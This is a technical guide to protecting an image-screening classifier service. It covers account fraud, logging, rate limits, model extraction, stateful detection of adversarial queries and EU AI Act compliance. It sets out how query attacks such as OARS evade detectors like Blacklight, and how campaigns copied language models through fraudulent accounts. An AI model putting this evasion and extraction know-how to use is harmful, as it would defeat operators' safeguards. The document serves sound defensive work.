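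Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up with an AI video company from 251 internet addresses. It dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, whereas Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* gives the period as one month. Either way, that averages over 400 attempts per address, so a cap on sign-ups per address would have stopped most of them. Attackers can evade such a cap with residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections.

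Stronger checks raise the price of each account:

- **Phone numbers** are a weak check, since people can rent them. OpenAI requires phone verification for a customer's first API key but not for later ones, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*
- **Identity documents** are harder to multiply. Under the rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, with a government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI asks for this only for certain products and features. An attacker can still pay other people to verify accounts.
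- **Payment cards** cost the attacker something and leave a trail. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic to link accounts that belonged to one of the campaigns.
- **Passkeys**, which replace passwords with a private key on the user's device, are Okta's preferred remedy. Okta has not seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may only mean that few services require them. A passkey proves control of a key and doesn't stop one person from registering several accounts.

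The screening company has few customers and can ask each for business records. It should set limits per organisation, because the forum could get around a limit per key by creating more keys. The forum can't check identities as easily, since many honest members would leave rather than show a passport. It could ask for documents only from accounts that share a device or payment card with a banned member, while allowing for innocent matches from families and shared computers.

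### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

If the company later finds a successful adversarial example, it needs to trace the queries that led to it. For each request, including those that the gateway refused, the log should contain:

- the time, a request number, the path and the status code;
- the account, the number of the credential (never the key itself) and the internet address;
- a code for the forum member who uploaded the photo;
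- the model version, preprocessing settings and thresholds;
- the scores that the model computed and the response that the caller received;
- a keyed hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint computed with a secret key.

All the forum members' photos arrive under one account, so without the member code, a photo can be traced only to the forum. The forum can assign each member a random code and keep the list of names itself. The hash shows when someone has sent exactly the same file twice. It needs a secret key because anyone who obtained a log of ordinary hashes could test whether a particular photo was in it. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, so linking the hundreds of near-identical images in an attack requires either the photos or a fingerprint designed to stay similar for similar images.

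The log should also record new credentials, changes to roles and thresholds, and model deployments. It belongs in a separate cloud account where operators can't delete entries, since an intruder with an operator's credentials may try to remove the evidence.

Keeping the photos would help an investigation most, and storage is cheap. At 200 kilobytes each, 100,000 photos take up only 20 gigabytes. But the company would then hold a collection of private pictures, some of which may be illegal to keep. Google Cloud advises against logging what users send to a model unless the company's policy explicitly permits it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole users' prompts from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, made 125 endpoints ineligible for its option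 that promises not to keep data.

The company can keep the log for longer than the photos, and six months seems reasonable. METR's thief was active for three weeks, so a log kept for only seven days would have lost the start of the theft. For photos, the company could keep only those from accounts already under suspicion, encrypt them with a separate key and delete them after 30 days unless investigators need them. It would then have no copies of the photos an attacker sent before coming under suspicion, and would have to reconstruct that part of the attack from the scores and times in the log.

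## Limiting query rates and detecting attack queries

Logs help the company trace an attack after someone has noticed it, while rate limits and stateful detection work as the queries arrive. A rate limit caps how many requests a caller can send in a given period. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find those that look like steps in an attack.

### The token bucket

Many gateways enforce rate limits with a token bucket. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most b tokens. The gateway adds r tokens per second until the bucket is full and removes one for each request. When the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses requests, normally with HTTP error 429 ("Too Many Requests"). A full bucket lets an honest customer send a short burst, such as an album of photos, without raising the long-run limit of r requests per second.

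A caller who starts with a full bucket has b tokens and receives at most r × t more in t seconds. Each request uses one token, so the caller can send at most

b + r·t

requests in that time, and someone with k accounts can send k times as many. The shortest time in which k accounts can send Q queries is therefore

t = (Q/k − b) / r

or no time at all if Q/k is b or less.

If the forum gives each member a bucket of ten upload tokens and refills it at ten a day, one member can send 310 photos in 30 days. An attack that needs 5,000 queries takes 499 days with one account and four days with 100. With 500 accounts, the attacker can send every query immediately because the full buckets already hold 5,000 tokens. New accounts should therefore start with an almost empty bucket. If each of the 500 accounts started with one token, the same attack would take most of a day.

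Amazon's API Gateway allows 10,000 requests per second by default, with a bucket of 5,000, according to AWS's *How do I increase and manage API Gateway throttling quotas?* These limits cover all traffic in one region for the company that runs the service, so one caller could use the whole allowance, and Square Attack's 5,000 queries would fit in the bucket. To prevent this, the company has to set a lower limit for each client in what Amazon calls a usage plan. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes such settings as targets and warns that callers can sometimes exceed them, so a company that relies on an exact query budget should also keep its own count.

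Two mistakes can loosen a rate limit without anyone noticing. One is to keep a separate count on each gateway machine, so that a caller who reaches three machines gets three times the limit. The other is to deduct only one token for a whole batch of images.

### Callers, addresses, the whole service and the month

| Limit | What it is good for | How an attacker gets around it | Who else it may hurt |
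|---|---|---|---|
| Per caller | Sharing capacity fairly, slowing long attacks | More accounts | Customers with sudden busy periods |
| Per internet address | Floods from callers who haven't logged in | Proxies | People who share an address, as in a school or on a mobile network |
| Whole service | Preventing overload | It doesn't single out attackers | Everyone, if one caller uses it up |
| Quota per day or month | Capping costs and bulk copying | More accounts, or a longer wait | A customer whose traffic has grown |

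The screening company can't limit forum members by IP address, because all their photos arrive from the forum's server. Either the forum has to enforce the limit, or the company can use the member codes in its logs to count each member's queries.

A quota can restrict attacks that a per-second limit allows. The forum sends 100,000 photos a month, or one every 26 seconds on average. A limit of one per second leaves room for busy evenings, but someone with the forum's stolen credentials could send about 2.5 million extra queries in a month, enough to run Square Attack to its query limit on nearly 500 photos. A monthly quota of 150,000 would leave about 50,000 extra queries, enough for ten photos. A daily quota of 10,000 would stop the thief after roughly 6,700 extra queries on the first day, and the forum would probably complain that evening.

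The main drawback of a query limit is that a thief can use up the forum's quota and leave it without screening. If the forum publishes photos that the service has refused to check, a member could upload junk until the limit is reached and then post a banned photo without altering it. The forum should hold unscreened photos until the service can check them.

### What published limits mean for an attacker

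Face-recognition services publish their query limits, so it is possible to work out how long an attack would take. Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists a limit of 20 transactions a minute for free accounts and ten a second for paid ones. The paid limit applies to each resource, or separately created copy of the service. A paid customer can create ten resources in most regions, for a total of 100 transactions a second. Microsoft considers requests for higher limits case by case and asks what the customer uses the service for.

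Amazon's Rekognition allows between 5 and 100 image requests a second for most operations, depending on the operation and region, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*. Each region has its own limit, so an attacker with one account could send 300 requests a second to the same model if the three fastest regions all run it. Kaznacheev and colleagues put the starting limit for paying customers of Face++ at about three queries a second.

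The table shows how long it takes to send different numbers of queries at a steady rate, ignoring bursts.

| Limit | 21 queries | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum member, 10 a day | 2 days | 2.7 years | 274 years |
| Azure Face, free, 20 a minute | 1 minute | 8.3 hours | 35 days |
| Face++, about 3 a second | 7 seconds | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| Azure Face, paid, 10 a second | 2 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
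| Ten paid Azure resources, or Rekognition's fastest operations in one region, 100 a second | Under a second | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The first figure, 21, is the median number of queries DPAttack needed against Google's image-labelling service in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The second is roughly the number the forehead patch needed. Neither attack was run against these face services, so the times are only a guide. The patch might take longer than the table suggests, because Kaznacheev and colleagues seem to count each candidate patch as one query, although their method compares four pairs of photos for each candidate. On a service that compares one pair per request, the attack would need 40,000 requests, which would take 33 hours on Azure's free tier or 67 minutes at ten requests a second.

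They argue that such limits make large attacks slow and expensive. This is reasonable for the free tier, but the paid limits add little delay, and 10,000 queries would cost $10 at a price of, say, $1 per 1,000 photos.

Rate limits protect well against overload and excessive bills. In the CrowdStrike case mentioned earlier, someone with stolen access sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A limit of ten requests per second would have let through about 1,200. Limits also slow bulk copying, which can take millions of queries.

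Rate limits do little against an attack that needs 21 queries. To stretch those queries over a month, the forum would have to allow fewer than one upload a day, and honest members would leave. A rate limit can only hold back an attack that needs many more queries than honest use does. It has no effect on a transfer attack, which sends only one query. Hardening the classifier makes a given limit more useful, because label-only attacks then fail on many more photos within the same number of queries.

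### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can use model extraction to copy the simplest models exactly. The toy classifier used earlier computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and an attacker who sees the score can copy it with four queries. The query (0, 0, 0) returns the constant term, which is 0 here, and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. Many services return a probability p instead of the score, but for this type of model the attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p / (1 − p)).

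In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method and related ones to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML. These were the first well-known attacks of this kind on commercial prediction services. A linear model with 150,528 inputs would take 150,529 queries to copy, or about four hours at ten queries a second. A neural network can't be solved this simply, so the attacker collects many answers and trains a substitute on them. The substitute will differ from the original in places but may still be good enough to build transfer attacks.

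The largest known cases involve language models. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to one company, MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests with matching patterns and coordinated timing, apparently to share the load.

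According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, and at that rate a limit of one request per second per account would not have triggered.

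With a quota of 100 exchanges a day per account, reaching the same peak would have taken about 30,000 accounts. But the accounts in the February report averaged only about 670 exchanges each in total, which they could have sent within a week under that quota. A copier needs more accounts under a quota, and the cost of each account depends on identity checks.

Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends comparing each account's usage with its subscription and watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. It also recommends that companies share data, because the campaigns spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Some copying leaves few patterns. Internazionale reports that Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations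 to Claude and trained on the responses. The content of those requests would look much like ordinary use because real users wrote them.

The screening company faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A rival could sign up as a customer of the forum's size and collect answers for 100,000 ordinary photos a month within its quota. The contract can forbid this, but no query limit high enough for the forum's needs would prevent it.

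### How stateful detection works

Rate limits count queries without looking at them. Stateful detection uses the fact that most query-based attacks send many versions of one image. Square Attack, for example, changes one square at a time, so each query is nearly the same as an earlier one. Ordinary uploads mostly show different things. Detection takes four steps:

1. **Fingerprint.** The service reduces each photo to a set of short codes. Unlike the file hash in the logs, these have to survive small changes, so the service rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the photo into small pieces and hashes each piece separately.
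2. **Comparison.** It looks up the codes in a store of codes from earlier photos.
3. **Threshold.** If enough codes match, it flags the photo as a near-copy. Some systems wait for a run of near-copies before they raise an alarm.
4. **Response.** The company acts on the flag, for instance by slowing the account or asking a person to look.

Because of the rounding, small changes often leave a piece's code unchanged. With bands 50 grey levels wide, the values 112, 118, 131 and 140 all fall in the band from 100 to 149. An attacker can raise or lower each of them by up to nine levels, and the piece still gets the same code. A value of 148 would cross into the next band if raised by two levels, but this would change only the codes of the pieces that contain it.

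The store also lets the company link near-identical photos without keeping the photos themselves, a problem the privacy rules for logs left unresolved.

### Blacklight and the attacks that weakened it

The first stateful detector, from 2020, compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compares every query with a single store for the whole service (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). For speed, Blacklight keeps only a random selection of each photo's codes.

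Blacklight works well against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. Liu and colleagues ran six existing label-only attacks against a classifier protected by Blacklight. It detected five of them every time and the sixth 95 percent of the time. Detection took between 2 and 11 queries on average, with two for ADBA and nine for HopSkipJump. A rate limit strict enough to stop an attack that early would be unacceptable to honest users.

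Attacks designed to evade the detector do better. OARS, from 2023, uses the detector's refusals to learn how much its queries must differ from one another, then adapts an existing attack to keep them that different. Larger differences make each answer less informative, which limits how different the attacker can make the queries. Lee and colleagues tested OARS against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet photos, with up to 50,000 queries each. It succeeded on 35 percent of the photos when combined with HopSkipJump and 55 percent with the boundary attack. Both versions failed on all 20 CIFAR-10 images. With so few photos, the true ImageNet rates could be 20 points higher or lower.

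The successful HopSkipJump attacks took about 23,000 queries on average. Lee and colleagues give 20,000 to 24,000 as the usual number without any defence, so avoiding detection added almost no queries when the attack succeeded. At ten uploads a day, a forum member would need more than six years to make 23,000 queries, so the upload limit would stop an attack that Blacklight missed. Someone with paid access at ten queries a second would need about 38 minutes.

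Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight with a simpler attack of their own, which exploits the difference between the similarity Blacklight is supposed to measure and the quick approximation it computes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight did not detect a version of DPAttack adapted to evade it.

### Looking at the scores as well

A detector that relies only on similarity can mistake legitimate queries that look alike for an attack. In tests by Lee and colleagues, stills from a fixed camera caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. Their own detector therefore adds a second phase that checks the scores for a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack proceeds, while the scores of camera stills should fluctuate without a trend.

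The first phase collects runs of similar photos, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and secret random values that make the codes harder to predict. Once a run contains at least 15 photos, the second phase takes the model's score for the label that it gave the first photo and follows that score through the run. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

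Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of photos in the run, ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k photos apart, and the sum covers several values of k. With 15 photos and only k = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6. Unrelated scores would give a value at least that high about 1 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7, which unrelated scores would match or exceed about 39 percent of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5 percent, so it would flag only the first run. The method also works on label-only attacks, because the service computes the scores even if it doesn't return them.

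The table gives averages over five attacks. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries that the detector flagged. "Tuned" means Lee and colleagues searched for the settings that made Blacklight most accurate overall.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
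| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two phases | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The two-phase detector does much better than Blacklight on similar photos. In a separate test, it flagged none of 100 sequences of camera stills in either dataset's version, while Blacklight with its recommended settings flagged nearly all of them. Neither OARS attack got past the first phase on any of the 20 ImageNet photos, although that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14 percent.

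The abstract gives the false positive rate as "at most 0.06", but 0.06 is the ImageNet average, and the rate for the boundary attack was 0.09. The paper also defines the rate in two ways, as the share of honest queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are honest. If the detector received 7,000 honest queries and 1,000 attack queries and flagged every attack query, a rate of 0.06 would mean 420 false alarms under the first definition and about 64 under the second.

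The robustness tests also did not include an attack designed against the second phase. OARS failed against this detector, which is encouraging, but OARS predates it, and any new defence needs to be tested against attacks adapted to it.

The detector can also be too slow. On ImageNet, it identified an attack within about 45 queries on average, but DPAttack had already fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 55 percent of photos after 50. An extra check that takes little compute might help. A label-only attack sends many images close to the decision boundary, so the company could count how many of a member's photos score within a small range of the threshold, such as two points. Lee and colleagues correctly object that an attacker near the boundary may already be close to success, but the check needs no fingerprints and can run alongside them.

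At the forum's limit of ten uploads a day, 45 queries take four and a half days, so the store has to keep a record of each photo for at least that long. Lee and colleagues use Bloom filters, compact tables that occasionally report a match for an item that was never added. Each filter has a maximum size of 100,000. If that means 100,000 codes, a filter would fill up after about 1,300 photos at 75 codes each, or ten hours of the forum's traffic. A month of traffic produces 7.5 million codes.

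The filter's error rate matters more than its memory use. A filter for 7.5 million codes needs only about 6 megabytes at the paper's error rate of 5 percent. But a photo counts as similar if more than seven of its 75 codes match, so a full filter with that error rate would wrongly count about 3 percent of completely new photos as similar. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent takes roughly 14 megabytes and practically eliminates these false matches.

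### Why most flagged accounts would be honest

Suppose the forum has 100,000 accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector's true positive rate of 1.00 and false positive rate of 0.06 hold for accounts. The detector flags all 100 attackers and 5,994 of the 99,900 honest members, so only 1.6 percent of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

In general, if π is the share of accounts that attack, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

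πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Because attackers are so rare here, the false positive rate F matters far more than the detection rate T. F would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half the flags to be correct. If T were halved, the system would still catch 50 attackers, and honest members would be no worse off.

The real figures could be better or worse, because Lee and colleagues measured queries and short sequences rather than accounts. If each honest upload had an independent 6 percent chance of a flag, a member with ten uploads would have a 46 percent chance of at least one. But false alarms probably cluster on certain members, such as those who post video frames or nearly identical holiday pictures. Popular memes are another likely source, since thousands of members may repost the same picture with small differences. The hardest case is the honest member who believes a refusal was a mistake,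 crops the photo and tries again, because for the first few uploads that member behaves exactly like an attacker.

### What to do with a flag

Suspending every flagged account would punish about 60 honest members for each attacker. The company and the forum need responses that cause honest members little inconvenience, and they should reserve severe ones for cases that a person has confirmed.

When a photo passes the classifier after a run of similar photos that failed, the best first response is to hold it for a moderator, who will still see the gun. An honest member whose photo is held would notice only a delay. If each of the 6,094 flagged accounts produced one such photo and each photo took ten seconds to check, checking them all would take about 17 hours.

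The delay also slows an attacker, as releasing scores in a daily file would. If flagged members wait 12 hours to learn whether a photo appeared, 21 successive queries take more than ten days.

The forum should not tell users that a photo was refused because it resembles earlier ones. OARS depends on such refusals to work out what the detector allows. Holding the photo in the ordinary review queue reveals less. Returning deliberately wrong answers carries the risks described earlier, and according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the people running large copying campaigns already check the quality of responses to detect countermeasures.

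Before suspending anyone, the forum can require a second sign that doesn't depend on similar photos, such as a device shared with a banned member. If this second check catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest members, independently of the first, it leaves 90 attackers and about 120 honest members. A moderator could review those 210 accounts at five minutes each in under 18 hours. The final decision should be based on the photos themselves, and the member should be able to appeal.

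The screening company should never block the forum's whole account because of one member's uploads. It can slow or hold requests with that member's code and tell the forum why. A flag on the forum's credentials as a whole is more serious when there are thousands of near-copies that match no member's upload, because this suggests that someone has stolen the credentials. Replacing them is then the right response, and it causes the forum very little trouble even if the alarm was false.

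Published false positive rates come from datasets such as ImageNet and a few camera recordings, so the company should measure its own. It can run the detector for a month without acting on the flags while the forum's moderators check a random sample. Checking 300 flagged accounts is enough to tell whether about 2 percent or 40 percent belong to attackers, and the company can then decide how much delay a flag justifies.

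## Meeting legal and standards requirements and documenting the evidence

Customers and regulators may ask the screening company to prove that its classifier resists attack and that its limits on callers work. The main EU legal text on this is Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It mentions adversarial examples but sets no minimum level of resistance to them, and most of the technical standards that should supply the detail are unfinished.

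### What Article 15 requires

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education or access to essential services. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the loan classifier described earlier would be high-risk. It doesn't include screening photos for a forum, so Article 15 probably doesn't bind the screening company. The article is still a useful template, and a large customer could write its requirements into a contract. The forum may also have to publish indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is, because the Digital Services Act requires this of all but the smallest platforms.

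Article 15 gives the provider, the company that sells a high-risk system under its own name, three duties. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. It must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising in its surroundings. It must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control model flaws, attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial examples.

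The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* also places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. This can confuse testers, because researchers call accuracy on these examples "robust accuracy", yet it is evidence for the cybersecurity duty. The robustness duty concerns ordinary faults, such as a mismatched image decoder, so a provider's "robustness report" that covers only adversarial examples does not address it.

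The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in the cybersecurity paragraph is also hard to apply to a forum member, who is allowed to upload photos. The sensible reading is that the member is unauthorised because they have no authority to change the classifier's output. Otherwise the paragraph would not cover many of the people who send adversarial examples.

### When it applies

The EU postponed these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 24 July 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026.

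The Commission had proposed to start the transition period for Article 15 only once it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties. If the provider significantly changes the design after that date, all of those duties apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule on design changes could discourage security fixes. A lender that launched its classifier in November 2027 might delay replacing it with a hardened one, because the replacement could make the product subject to all the new duties.

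### The draft standard on cybersecurity

A provider can choose how to meet Article 15, but following a harmonised standard makes this easier. The Commission requests such standards from European standards bodies and cites them in the Official Journal. A system that conforms to a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

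The most relevant draft is prEN 18282. Its public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the scope, principles, many definitions and a contents list, but not the requirements. The scope repeats the kinds of attack in Article 15 and states that the standard provides objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. The contents list shows separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling evasion attacks. A later chapter on testing covers the choice of attacks, the design of the test, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the events in a system's life that call for a test, and acceptance criteria.

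Three points in the sample matter for the screening company:

- The draft can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk, so the company could follow it voluntarily.
- It leaves out conventional cybersecurity. Following it would not show that the firewall or the login works, and the company needs other standards for those.
- It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation. A sticker or heavy crop might not fit that definition, but the draft's broader term, model evasion, would cover both. A company that tested only small changes could therefore miss part of what the standard covers.

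The draft also lets a provider use another measure when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the substitution in its documentation. This flexibility makes sense while methods are changing so fast, but it makes the quality of the written justification important.

National standards bodies collected comments on the draft from mid-May to mid-July 2026. The listing from Germany's standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives a closing date of 15 July and offers copies from €149.80. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The legal presumption would apply only once the Commission has also cited the published standard in the Official Journal.

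Objections from the enquiry may not change the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the AI standards by the end of 2026. Under the *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee then addresses the comments in the next version. The update doesn't mention prEN 18282, but if the measure applies to it, a provider could spend 2027 preparing to meet a standard with known faults.

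Outsiders have also criticised how the bodies work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of these standards more transparent. Providers have good reason to want this, since the standards will largely determine what counts as enough testing.

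### The draft standard on robustness

The robustness standard is much further behind. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the EN 18229 series. Part 2 now covers transparency, and robustness has become Part 5. The Part 5 project began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, which gives no publication date.

The first deadline is sixteen months after that start. The plan for prEN 18282 allowed about eight months from enquiry to publication. On the same schedule, the robustness draft would have to go to enquiry by late March 2027 to be published before 2 December. Until then, providers can use a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, although it still refers to the old Part 2.

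### Why there is no numerical pass mark

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This requirement covers systems as different as medical scanners, credit scoring and programs that sort job applications. A perturbation budget of 8/255 limits how much each pixel in an image can change, so it can't be applied to a loan application.

A single legal threshold for robust accuracy would work badly even for image classifiers alone. If the law required 60 percent at the usual l∞ budget, all ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested would fail, since the best reached 54.1 percent. A CIFAR-10 model with 66.7 percent would pass, although its robust accuracy was only 7.8 percent when the attacker could make a different kind of change to the image.

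*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand and where it operates. The Commission asked for standards that offer at least a range of technical options, but the paper finds that the planned standards, written to cover every sector, don't yet give that much detail. It proposes adding layers of more specific standards for particular contexts.

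*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) criticises the gap between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research. It aims to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage. These could help more than setting a pass mark, because the choice of test method often matters more than the threshold. In Croce and Hein's tests, one classifier kept 89 percent accuracy under one version of Auto-PGD and zero under another. Without a rule on which method to use, a provider could truthfully report the 89 percent figure.

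A general standard could therefore require providers to state the attacker, the budget, the query limit and the number of photos, to run several kinds of attack and to check for gradient masking. Each provider would still set its own pass mark based on the harm that errors cause, as the screening company did with its 85 percent. The contents list of prEN 18282 doesn't make clear whether it goes this far. The four clauses on adversarial testing together take up about one page and the clause on acceptance criteria less than one, which leaves little room for detailed methods or separate thresholds for different tasks.

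### What voluntary guidance asks for

Companies outside the Act's high-risk categories, or outside Europe, can choose from several voluntary guidance documents. RAND lists baseline controls for AI systems in operation. The UK government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Following ETSI's text doesn't create the Act's presumption of conformity, because the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

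In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. The overlays would select and adapt controls for particular uses of AI. One of them covers predictive AI, which includes classifiers.

The guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) remains a useful short checklist. The NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote it with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

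| Guidance | Authentication | Rate limits | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, controls for operation | Yes, with a separate token for each application | Not named | Not named, but asks for a bug bounty for jailbreaks |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes | Asks for protection against overload, not a query limit per caller | Asks for penetration tests, not tests with adversarial examples |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Asks for access controls on APIs without fixing the method | Yes, as an example of how to protect an API | Asks for security testing before release and a design that withstands adversarial attacks |
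| 2024 joint guidance | Yes, for APIs | Not named, but asks operators to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs | Yes, by name |

None of the four texts explicitly includes all three measures. A company could follow every item on RAND's list and still allow unlimited queries to a classifier that nobody had tested with adversarial attacks. RAND also recommends automated anomaly detection for internal systems but only general monitoring for misuse in customer-facing products, where the screening company faces most of its attackers. The company would do better to combine the UK code's advice on rate limits with the joint guidance's advice on testing. It would still have to set its own query limits, because none of the texts gives a number.

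### An evidence table for the image-screening service

The table below applies the requirements to the screening service. Each row's owner is responsible for keeping it up to date, but someone else should run the test where possible, because a developer whose bonus depends on a release is a poor judge of whether the attack was strong enough.

| Requirement | Test or control | Record kept | Owner | Retest after |
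|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Fresh sample of unaltered photos, with banned and harmless ones counted separately | Both error rates with 95 percent intervals, sample, thresholds | Model developer | Retraining, a new threshold, a customer with different photos |
| Resilience to faults | Damaged files, a different image decoder, a timeout | Change in accuracy, and whether the forum held unscreened photos | Operator | New image library, hardware or serving software |
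| Resistance to members' adversarial examples | Transfer and label-only attacks, 300 queries per photo, pass mark 85 percent | Result for each photo, attack code, settings, random seeds, altered images | Tester | New model, preprocessing or upload limit; a stronger published attack |
| Resistance to callers who see scores | Square Attack, 5,000 queries per photo | The same, plus the response format | Tester | New model, response format or quota |
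| Closed network routes | The connection attempts from the Kubernetes example, and an outside request for the model list | Status codes before and after the policy, date | Operator | Any change to the gateway, cluster or firewall |
| Authentication and roles | Requests with no token, an expired token, the wrong audience and the wrong scope | Four refusals, gateway version | Access administrator | New gateway or login software, new role |
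| Query limits | Requests beyond the limit through every gateway machine, including a batch | Number of images accepted before the first refusal | Operator | New gateway machine, customer plan or batch size |
| Detection | A recorded attack replayed among ordinary uploads | Share of attack queries flagged, delay, false alarms | Security lead | New detector settings, new attack on detectors |
| Response | A drill with a supposedly stolen credential | Minutes until the gateway refuses it | Security lead | New staff or supplier, every real incident |
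| Logging | One test attack reconstructed from the logs alone | The reconstruction beside the tester's own list of queries | Access administrator | New log format or storage period |

The record has to be detailed enough for another tester to repeat the result. For high-risk systems, the Act requires dated and signed test reports, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. It also requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. The draft standard on logging, described in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, goes further where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, and would require logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

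Images of child abuse are illegal to possess in most countries, so the company can't build its own test set for that category. An organisation with legal permission to hold such images would have to run the test and return only the results.

### Evidence that a control exists and evidence that it works

Compliance checks often cover only whether a document or setting is in place. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes yes-or-no checks such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. This is a reasonable start because a missing report is easy to spot, but a completed report can describe a test that used only a weak attack.

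| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A settings page with the login turned on | A recent request without a login that the server refused |
| Network policy | The policy file in the cluster | A blocked connection that succeeded before the policy |
| Upload limit | A setting of ten a day | An eleventh upload refused, whichever machine receives it |
| Adversarial test | A report of 87 percent robust accuracy | The same attack code defeating a model known to be weak, and passed checks for gradient masking |
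| Stateful detection | A contract for the detector and a screen of alerts | A replayed attack that it flagged, with a measured false alarm rate |

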